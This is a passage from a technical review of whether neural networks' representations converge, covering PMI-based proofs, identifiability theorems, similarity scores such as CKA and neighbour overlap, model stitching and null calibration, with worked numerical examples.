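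The learner assigns a vector to each observation, and the inner product of two vectors is its estimate of the log odds that the pair is real and not random. Let *p* be the share of real pairs in training, *P*(*a*, *b*) the probability that a real pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) how often each occurs overall. A random pair consists of *a* and *b* with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair is real are

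*p* *P*(*a*, *b*) / ((1 − *p*) *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)).

Taking logarithms gives

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + log [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair, so a perfect learner's inner products equal PMI plus a constant.

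Suppose there are four events (beach, sea, office and desk), each with probability 0.25. Beach and sea form one group, and office and desk form the other. Each event co-occurs with itself with probability 0.10, with the other member of its group with probability 0.10, and with each member of the other group with probability 0.025. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Pair | Probability together | Probability by chance | PMI | PMI + 0.223 |
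|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Different groups | 0.025 | 0.0625 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

With a constant of 0.223, one coordinate is enough. If beach and sea are at 0.83 and office and desk at −0.83, the products are 0.69 within each group and −0.69 across groups, as required. This constant arises when training uses five real pairs for every four random ones, since log(5/4) = 0.223.

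It is also the smallest constant that works. The 16 inner products between the four vectors add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which can't be negative, but the 16 PMI values add up to −3.57. Adding 0.223 to each brings the total to zero. A larger constant gives every event the same extra coordinate, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. More generally, Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that PMI doesn't vary too much between different events.

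A second learner trained only on captions works from the same table of probabilities, so it reaches the same kernel, even though neither learner has been trained on the other's data. It might put the office captions at 0.83 and the beach captions at −0.83, but which group gets the positive sign doesn't affect the inner products.

This proof avoids the problem with the simplicity step because the loss applies directly to the inner products, leaving no later layer to undo a stretch. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a network's hidden layers. It also doesn't cover networks trained to predict the next word, which need separate theorems.

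### When a caption fits several images

The agreement also depends on the one-to-one link between images and captions. Suppose writers use one caption for both the beach and the office, and another for both the sea and the desk. Each caption then has probability 0.5. The first caption co-occurs with itself with probability 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.25, which is what chance would give. Every other pair of captions also co-occurs at the chance rate. Every PMI is therefore 0, and a learner trained only on the captions finds no structure.

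Real captions leave things out too. Huh and colleagues raise this objection, asking whether language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two modalities share and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models can agree. More detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, which gives this hypothesis some support. They add that the limit may not matter much in practice, since CLIP, a model trained to keep only what images and captions have in common, does well on many purely visual tasks.

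This is a reasonable reply, but the amount of shared information isn't a good guide to how much two models will agree, because agreement also depends on which distinctions the captions preserve. If one caption covered the beach and the sea and the other covered the office and the desk, a caption would still provide one bit about which of the four events happened, as in the previous example. But the PMI values would now be 0.47 and −0.92, and all the structure would survive.

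### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested this endpoint by comparing colours in images and text. For images, they sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs and counted how often each pair of colours appeared within four pixels of each other. They then computed the PMI for each pair and placed the colours in three dimensions so that colours with high PMI were close together.

For language, they put 20 colour words into sentences such as "This color is red" and took the representations from two language models, one trained contrastively. They arranged these in three dimensions as well, then rotated, shifted, scaled and flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB, the standard map of human colour perception. All the arrangements looked roughly alike.

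The study shows that simple co-occurrence in images contains much of the colour structure that language models learn. It is weaker evidence that networks converge on PMI, because the visual arrangement came from counts rather than from a trained vision network, and the researchers judged the match by eye. Colour may also be an unusually easy case, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface and have similar colours.

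### Shared data and shared fashions

Networks may also develop similar representations because developers train them on the same data. Many language models learn from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks on datasets with varying amounts of overlap. Pairs with more overlap generally had higher CKA similarity, even on unfamiliar data, so shared data is one cause of similarity.

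To separate the effect of tasks from that of data, they trained pairs of networks on identical images of coloured shapes and digits but varied which properties each network had to identify. The networks' representations were least similar when one had to identify the shape and the other the digit. They became more similar as the tasks overlapped more, until both networks had to identify shape, digit and colour. This supports Huh and colleagues, but the networks also had more properties to identify as the overlap grew, so either change could explain the result. The link between overlap and similarity was strongest when the tasks and data overlapped together.

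Training on many of the same files could explain much of the similarity between two chatbots' representations, but it can't explain similarity between a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text, because they have no training files in common.

Research fashion and shared hardware limits are harder to rule out, and Huh and colleagues list them as a limitation without answering it. Li and colleagues and Park can't rule them out either, because they compared networks with the same architecture. A better test would compare networks built on very different principles, but few of those perform well enough to be informative.

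### Statistics of what?

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that representations are converging and that kernels are a good way to compare them, but denies that this supports the Platonic reading. Kernels describe only relations between inputs, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic about how often things occur together in the data. The idea of a reality behind the data is an addition to the mathematics. In the beach and office example, the result depended only on the table of probabilities.

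The paper offers an alternative based on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People group things into categories because the categories are useful, and the members of a category may resemble one another without all sharing a property. Images and text fit together because the same people take photographs and write about them, within limits set by the physical world. Networks would then be converging on the structure of current human practice, which changes over time.

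Huh and colleagues had already conceded part of this by allowing that an "event" may be only a label that links observations, with no further physical meaning. They suggest that the joint distribution of these labels could be the Platonic reality. That makes their claim easier to defend, but it removes much of the difference between a model of reality and a model of the data.

A matching kernel also does not determine what a representation is about. The coordinate that separates the beach from the office could stand for the seaside, for blue pictures or for places people go on holiday. *The Concept of Representation in ML* calls this the disjunction problem, and argues that similar relations between inputs can't explain why an internal state represents one of these things rather than another. It suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. For instance, one could show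 the network a grey beach and test whether it still predicts that the sea is nearby.

The Platonic and Wittgensteinian readings might also lead to different predictions. If networks converge on human practice, as the Wittgensteinian reading holds, then networks trained on photographs and texts from another century should agree with one another but have a somewhat different geometry from today's networks. If networks converge on a model of the world, as the Platonic reading holds, that difference should shrink as both sets of data grow to cover more of the world.

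## What has been proved about when representations agree?

Other theorems cover some of the networks and layers that Huh and colleagues' proof leaves out. The oldest shows that if two models give exactly the same output probabilities, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. When the probabilities are close but not identical, or the layer is further from the output, agreement requires much stronger assumptions.

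### Equal outputs

A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector *f*(*x*) in its last hidden layer. It also has a learned vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y* that could come next, and it gives *y* the probability

*p*(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other models have this form. So do ordinary image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens.

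Suppose a second model, with vectors *f*′(*x*) and *g*′(*y*) of the same length *M*, gives every token the same probability in every context. Pick a reference token *y*<sub>0</sub>. Dividing *p*(*y*|*x*) by *p*(*y*<sub>0</sub>|*x*) cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

*f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*<sub>0</sub>)) = *f*′(*x*) · (*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*<sub>0</sub>)).

Now choose *M* tokens, make the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*<sub>0</sub>) the columns of a matrix *L*, and do the same for the second model to get *L*′. The *M* equations become

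*L*<sup>T</sup>*f*(*x*) = *L*′<sup>T</sup>*f*′(*x*).

If both matrices are invertible, then *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where *A* = (*L*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*L*′<sup>T</sup>. The matrix *A* is also invertible and doesn't depend on *x*, so a single linear map converts one model's representations into the other's for every input. Researchers call this property linear identifiability.

The matrices are invertible if the *M* differences are linearly independent, which means none is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least *M* + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and much shorter vectors, so it easily has enough. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer has too few. Its outputs depend on only nine directions of *f*(*x*), and the other 503 could contain anything without affecting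 the outputs.

Even when the theorem applies, the two models can give inputs different distances and nearest neighbours. Suppose the first model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), so the second input is the first one's nearest neighbour. The second model doubles the first coordinate of every representation and halves the first entry of every *g*(*y*). The probabilities stay the same, but the inputs are now at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the third.

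The proof covers only the last hidden layer because it requires the log-probability ratios to be linear in *f*(*x*), and nonlinear layers separate earlier representations from the output. It also assumes that the models have the same list of possible outputs, so it doesn't apply when comparing a vision model with a language model.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Roeder and colleagues found that the models' representations come closer to a linear match with more data, more capacity and more training. However, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee a near-linear match.

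They first measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*p*/*p*′) weighted by the first model's probabilities. Very unlikely outputs hardly affect this average. But the derivation above recovers *f*(*x*) from the logarithms of the probabilities, where unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If one model gives a photograph of a cat a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of being a chair and another gives it 10<sup>−12</sup>, this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but the logarithms differ by 13.8.

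The proof uses this difference to construct two models. In the first, every *g*(*y*) has length *ρ*, and each *f*(*x*) is closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other label's. The second model swaps the vectors among the labels and moves each cluster of inputs along with its label. As *ρ* grows, both models give the same labels probabilities approaching 1, so the KL divergence approaches zero. But the clusters are arranged differently, and for some swaps no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulated example, raising *ρ* from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a standard measure of linear agreement, which is 1 for a perfect match, never exceeded 0.001.

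If each training input has only one correct label, two models can both have a training loss as close to zero as we like and still have very different representations, even in the last layer.

Nielsen and colleagues saw similar rearrangements in real training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last hidden layer. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses, although the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The KL divergence between these two models was 1.13, so this is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten clusters, so wider layers might not show this problem as clearly.

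They then defined a distance that does guarantee similarity, called the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares the models' log-probabilities after rescaling them by how much they vary, and takes the largest discrepancy over nearly all outputs, including unlikely ones. If this distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2*Mε* on a scale from 0 to 1, where *M* is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when *ε* is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

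Ordinary training doesn't directly minimise this distance, but it may still shrink as networks get larger. On a toy task of classifying points in a plane, increasing the width from 16 to 256 neurons reduced this distance between separately trained networks and made their representations more similar. This gives some support to the capacity hypothesis.

Near-optimal training does guarantee similarity under some other objectives. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from that of another. Suppose hidden variables *z* generate the data. Let *ρ* be the correlation of *z* between the two views, and *ρ*<sub>nl</sub> the next highest correlation, which belongs to nonlinear functions of *z*. If the loss is within *ε* of its minimum, the representation is within a mean squared distance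 of *ε*/(2(*ρ* − *ρ*<sub>nl</sub>)) of some linear map of *z*, and the bound for a rotation of *z* is only slightly larger. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, the first bound is 5*ε*. But the theorem assumes the representations have exactly the same distribution as *z*, which is hard to check when *z* is hidden.

### Earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to hidden layers. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after a given hidden layer stretch or shrink local distances by at most a factor of 1 + *L*. Then some combination of rotation, reflection and shift maps one hidden representation onto the other with an error of at most *c*√(2*L* + *L*<sup>2</sup>), where *c* doesn't depend on the network. At *L* = 0 the match is exact, but the bound rises quickly, to 0.14*c*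 at *L* = 0.01 and 0.46*c* at *L* = 0.1.

This condition rules out cases like the earlier doubling, where later layers have to halve distances in one direction. Some common training methods push networks towards preserving distances, but Nelson and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to test. It also seems hard for classifiers to meet, because they have to give very different photographs of dogs nearly the same output.

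They also separate two properties that the platonic representation hypothesis combines. A model is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same representation, and structurally identifiable if that representation matches the hidden variables behind the data. Their theorem proves the first property using only an assumption about the network, but the second needs a similar assumption about how the world generates data.

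### How training can select one solution

The theorems about equal outputs don't explain why training produces one network rather than another that computes the same function. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) addresses this question for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

The model is a stack of trainable matrices between two fixed invertible ones, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices. Both learn the same labels, which are a linear function of *x* plus random noise, but their inputs are *Z*<sub>A</sub>*x* and *Z*<sub>B</sub>*x*, for invertible matrices *Z*<sub>A</sub> and *Z*<sub>B</sub>. At the solutions that SGD favours, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and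 scale.

Minimising the loss isn't enough to produce this agreement, because almost all the solutions with the lowest loss have different kernels, as in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks. Ziyin and Chuang argue that SGD picks out the aligned ones because it updates the weights using only a few examples at a time. Even when the average loss is at its minimum, noise in the labels means that individual examples still pull the weights in different directions. To a first approximation, SGD with learning rate *η* minimises

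average loss + *η* × average squared length of the gradient from one example.

Among the weights with the lowest loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those with the smallest individual gradients. Ziyin and Chuang call this drift an entropic force, after forces in physics that energy alone can't explain.

A small example shows how this can cancel a difference between inputs. Two networks must output two independent signals, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, using one hidden layer. Both signals and the noise in both labels have variance 1. Network A receives *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, while network B receives 4*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. If the hidden layer contains *h*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, the output weights have to be 1/*h*<sub>1</sub> and 1/*h*<sub>2</sub>. The average squared gradient is then proportional to

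*c*(1/*h*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/*h*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) + 2(*h*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *h*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>),

where *c* is the total variance of the inputs, 2 for network A and 17 for network B. The first term comes from the first layer's weights and the second from the output weights. The formula treats *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> identically, so they are equal at the minimum. Both are 1 in network A and 1.71 in network B. The hidden layers differ only in scale, even though one network received a stretched input.

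Weight decay would instead minimise the sum of the squared weights. For network B this sum is

(*h*<sub>1</sub>/4)<sup>2</sup> + *h*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/*h*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/*h*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>,

which is smallest when *h*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1. In network A both are still 1, so the two kernels no longer match.

Weight decay is one of six ways in which Ziyin and Chuang say the alignment can fail:

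- Weight decay makes the hidden layers depend on how each network receives its input.
- Training in infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, removes the entropic force, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- Transforming the labels differently for the two networks gives them different representations, although transforming the inputs doesn't.
- A network can get stuck at a saddle point or local minimum.
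- Each network's data can contain features that the other's lacks.
- The loss can curve so sharply around the aligned solution that SGD's steps are too large to settle there. Researchers call this limit the edge of stability.

At least the third and fifth usually apply to a vision model and a language model, and many developers use weight decay. The *Z* matrices also lose no information, whereas captions do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* objects that, under the theorem, a network's layers are all identical up to rotation and scale, so the theorem can't capture what depth does in real networks.

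Still, the theorem shows how training could supply the premise missing from the combined argument, because SGD can favor some networks over others that compute the same function. The proof uses none of Huh and colleagues' three reasons for convergence.

### Two theorems and their tests

Weight decay can also help networks' representations agree, provided that the networks are trained on the same inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with a matrix *E* and reconstructs it with a matrix *W*. Under gradient flow without weight decay, *EE*<sup>T</sup> − *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* never changes, so the representation permanently depends on the random starting weights. Two runs keep the same directions in the data but stretch them by different amounts, so their CKA is almost surely below 1, however much data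 they are trained on. Adding weight decay, or requiring *W* to be the transpose of *E*, gives every run on the same data the same kernel.

Their experiments on linear autoencoders fit this theorem. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of 48 pairs met the criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

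A second theorem concerns two contrastive learners with different losses. In its simplified world, the number of inputs is finite, and the chance that two inputs occur together rises exponentially with their true similarity. One loss, InfoNCE, leads to inner products based on PMI, as in Huh and colleagues' proof. The other, the spectral contrastive loss, uses the same ratio of probabilities without the logarithm. A squared distance *D* in the first representation becomes

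2(1 − *e*<sup>−*D*/(2*t*)</sup>)

in the second, where *t* is a constant. When *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.19, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order stays the same, so with enough data the two learners agree on every input's nearest neighbours. But the larger distances shrink relative to the smaller ones, which keeps CKA below 1 however much data there is.

Exact agreement can take a lot of data. Shi and colleagues simulated this world and applied an unusually strict test, which required two learners to rank all the distances among eight inputs in the same order. No pair of learners passed after 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after about 17 billion.

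They also used CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, to train networks that don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Several of their preregistered predictions failed. They expected networks trained without weight decay to disagree about neighbours, but all 96 pairs agreed when trained on 250,000 images. The contrastive theorem suggests that learners with different losses should agree about neighbours, but all 64 pairs disagreed at 500,000 images. After a linear adjustment of the distances, an increasing function explained only about 15% of the remaining difference, rather than all of it as in the theorem. They correctly predicted that weight decay would produce agreement. The mechanisms in these theorems may matter in real networks, but the theorems don't yet reliably predict which networks will agree.

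### Shared structure in the data

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* traces agreement mainly to the data. In its model, every object has a few attributes, which are the same for all networks. Each network has its own direction for each attribute and represents an object as a weighted sum of the directions for that object's attributes, plus noise. If a network's directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two objects' representations depends mostly on how many attributes the objects share.

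Suppose each object has 20 equally weighted attributes, and a spaniel shares 12 with a wolf and two with a lorry. The inner products are then about 12/20 = 0.6 and 2/20 = 0.1. If noise and overlap between the directions together change each inner product by at most 0.1, every network places the spaniel closer to the wolf. If the spaniel's neighbours are the objects whose inner product with it is at least 0.2, every network includes all objects that share at least six attributes with the spaniel and excludes those that share fewer than two. Networks may disagree about objects that share two to five attributes. They may also rank distant objects differently, and unequal weights leave more room for disagreement.

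The paper tested this account on 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models. Features from sparse autoencoders usually agreed more about neighbours than the original representations did, especially across modalities. Subtracting each model's average representation increased agreement for every pair. Language models and text embedding models agreed less on rarer words, and the drop was roughly in line with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if the noise were sampling error. These results fit the model, which explains how shared attributes lead to shared neighbours. However, it assumes that all networks learn the same attributes and does not explain why they would.

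*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to hidden layers, using artificial languages. In these languages, rules expand one abstract symbol into more specific symbols and finally into the words of a sentence. Two languages share the rules applied first but have different later rules and vocabularies, so a sentence and its translation have the same abstract structure.

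The best way to predict the next word is to infer the abstract symbols from the words so far, then work back down to the next word. If each layer performs one step, the middle layers contain the shared symbols, while the outer layers contain symbols specific to each language. Translations should therefore have the most similar representations in the middle layers. Transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, even when separate models learned the two languages. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels of rules.

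Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from shared coordinates. A model can give two languages the same neighbourhoods but encode them in different directions, so a classifier trained on one language wouldn't work on the other. In their experiments, the languages came to share directions when enough training sentences mixed them. The theory also correctly predicted that, in real language models, subtracting from each layer the part that is linearly predictable from the previous layer would make the representations of different languages more similar. But the researchers built the shared structure into the artificial languages, so their theory doesn't show how much structure real languages share, or whether images share it too.

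The table lists what each result assumes and what the representations then have in common.

| Result | Main assumptions | What the representations share |
|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Equal output probabilities, varied outputs, last hidden layer | Everything up to an invertible linear map |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Nearly equal log-probabilities, even for unlikely outputs, in the last hidden layer | Approximately everything up to a linear map |
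| *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* | Nearly minimal loss, representations distributed like the hidden variables | Approximately the hidden variables, up to rotation |
| Nelson and colleagues | Equal outputs, later layers that nearly preserve distances | Approximately everything up to rotation, reflection and shift |
| Ziyin and Chuang | Deep linear networks, SGD without weight decay, same labels, invertible views of the same inputs | The kernel at every pair of layers, up to scale |
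| Shi and colleagues, autoencoder | Linear autoencoder, same data | The directions kept, and the whole kernel with weight decay |
| Shi and colleagues, contrastive model | Finite set of inputs, two different losses, unlimited data | The order of all distances |
| *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | Same attributes in every network, nearly perpendicular directions, little noise | Most close neighbours |
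| Doshi and colleagues | Languages with the same upper rules, one step of inference per layer | Neighbourhoods, mainly in the middle layers |

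## How is similarity between representations measured?

The theorems guarantee different kinds of agreement, from shared close neighbours to identical kernels. The scores researchers use on trained networks also measure different kinds of agreement, so two representations can agree perfectly on one score and hardly at all on another. Some scores also rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, which led to the 2026 dispute over convergence.

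### Neighbours, kernels and distances

All these scores compare two models on the same *n* inputs, or on *n* matched pairs such as photographs and their captions.

Neighbour overlap depends on which inputs each model places close together. Let *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) be the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in model A, and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) its *k* nearest neighbours in model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

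overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares whole kernels. One first subtracts each model's average representation from all its representations. If *K* and *L* are the two kernels after this centring,

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>*L*<sub>*ij*</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup> × Σ *L*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup>),

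where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets this as the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, with each kernel treated as one long list of numbers. CKA is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience. Each model gives a list of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, one for every pair of inputs. If *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> are these lists,

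RSA = correlation between rank(*D*<sub>A</sub>) and rank(*D*<sub>B</sub>),

where rank replaces each distance by its position in the order from smallest to largest.

Methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) find the weighted sums of one model's neurons that correlate best with weighted sums of the other's, then average those correlations.

The table shows what happens to each score when one of the two representations changes. It assumes ordinary straight-line distances.

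| Change | Neighbour overlap | Linear CKA | RSA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Uniform rescaling | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Any other invertible linear map | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Any change that keeps all distances in the same order | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a rotation does not change its versions of CKA and RSA if it does not change the measure they use to compare inputs. One common measure for RSA, 1 minus the correlation between two inputs' lists of neuron activities, does not meet this condition because a rotation can change each input's average activity.

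CCA ignores invertible linear maps, which seems to suit Roeder and colleagues' theorem that equal outputs guarantee agreement only up to such a map. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score that ignores these maps is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In that case, an invertible linear map can generally turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other, so the score must be the same for every arrangement.

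CCA also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. Suppose two representations each vary in two perpendicular directions, with variance 10 in one and 1 in the other. If the representations match on the high-variance direction and are otherwise unrelated, CKA is 100/101, or 0.99. If they match only on the low-variance direction, CKA is 1/101, or 0.01. The average squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

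To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights and used each score to match every layer with its counterpart in another copy. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, while no CCA method exceeded 15.1%. On transformers, however, all the scores worked to some extent, and one of the CCA scores was slightly better than most of the others.

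### Six inputs on a line

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Two models each place six inputs on a line.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Both models put the inputs into the same three close pairs, so every input has the same nearest neighbour in both. With *k* = 1, neighbour overlap is 1.

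For points on a line, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. The average position is 10.5 in each model. After subtracting this average, the products of corresponding positions add up to 201.5, and the squared positions add up to 401.5 in each model. CKA is therefore (201.5/401.5)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.25. RSA is about 0.32.

Model B swaps two of the pairs, which barely affects nearest neighbours but changes most of the long distances. When *k* increases to 2, no input has the same second-nearest neighbour in both models, so overlap drops to 0.5.

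*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) notes that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearby, not on how far apart they are, whereas CKA depends on the numerical similarities between all the inputs. To separate these two differences, the paper proposes a score that covers the whole dataset but still ignores the size of distances. The score is the fraction of links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. In the example, each tree has five links. The three links within pairs are the same and the two between pairs differ, so the score is 0.6.

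### Testing use instead of shape

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network (the receiver) can use the representation from another's early layers (the sender), whatever its shape. Researchers freeze both parts and train only the map between them. According to Klabunde and colleagues, this map is usually linear, applied to each token in transformers and to each image position in image networks. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver's original network, the two layers count as compatible.

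Two representations with different kernels can pass the stitching test because a linear stitch can undo a stretch. However, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from how well the kernels align. The result also depends on the direction of the stitch. Features from a network that recognises dog breeds could be used by one that only tells dogs from cats, but the reverse stitch would lack the information needed to name the breed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* therefore counts two representations as functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions.

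Even then, a successful stitch doesn't show that the networks represent the same things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, and trained and tested the stitch using only colour patches. The combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits, even though the patches contained no digits. The stitch only had to map red patches to activations that the later layers classified as one digit, green patches to activations they classified as another, and so on.

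Smith and colleagues replaced the sender network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. The stitches failed at the two earliest points but reached at least 96.6% accuracy at the later ones, compared with the network's own 76.1% on photographs. They also stitched a photograph classifier into a network trained on birdsong, and at the last layer the stitched network's accuracy was higher than the birdsong network's own accuracy on birdsong. They think stitching works in these cases because the sender's classes are well separated. When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell.

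Unusually, the stitch in these tests learns a different task from the receiver's. Smith and colleagues also ran a more standard version with coloured digits, where colour and shape both indicated the right class. A sender that relied on colour was still compatible with a receiver that relied on shape. This is a serious problem for using stitching as evidence of a shared model of the world, because stitching can't distinguish a network that has learned the intended property from one that relies on a shortcut.

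A stitch can also succeed by giving the receiver representations it would never normally receive. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of small image networks could act as senders to much earlier layers of other networks. They suspect that the stitch produces representations that are unfamiliar to the receiver but happen to lead to the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports stitches of this kind and examines an alternative called direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own representation of each input instead of the right answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that one must also compare which different inputs each network treats as the same. For example, the colour network gives two red patches the same label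 whatever is drawn on them, but the digit network doesn't.

Failed stitches are ambiguous too. There may be no suitable linear map, or training may not have found it.

### How size inflates the scores

Gröger and colleagues identified two reasons why larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One is width, the number of neurons in a layer.

CKA can be high even between unrelated representations if they are wide relative to the number of inputs. In a wide layer of random numbers, each input has a much larger inner product with itself than with other inputs, so two unrelated kernels look similar, with large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. If the numbers are independent and vary equally in every direction, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*) for *n* inputs and width *d*. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096.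 The effect is smaller when representations vary much more in some directions than in others, as they usually do in trained networks.

Width also inflates CKA when two representations share some signal. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which the true CKA, the value with unlimited inputs, is less than 1. If the number of inputs stays fixed and the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 regardless of the true value.

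Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline that doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in model B are a random selection from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so each has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in model A. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the expected overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. The average RSA score for unrelated representations also stays near zero, whatever the width.

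The other distortion comes from depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. If the scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,600 about 3.4. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but more layers still give more chances of a high score. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two distortions often occur together.

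### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by measuring what the same models would score if their inputs were wrongly paired. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each photograph goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
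3. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. They use 200 to 500 shuffles.
5. Put the original maximum and the shuffled ones in order and find the threshold *τ* that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the smallest.
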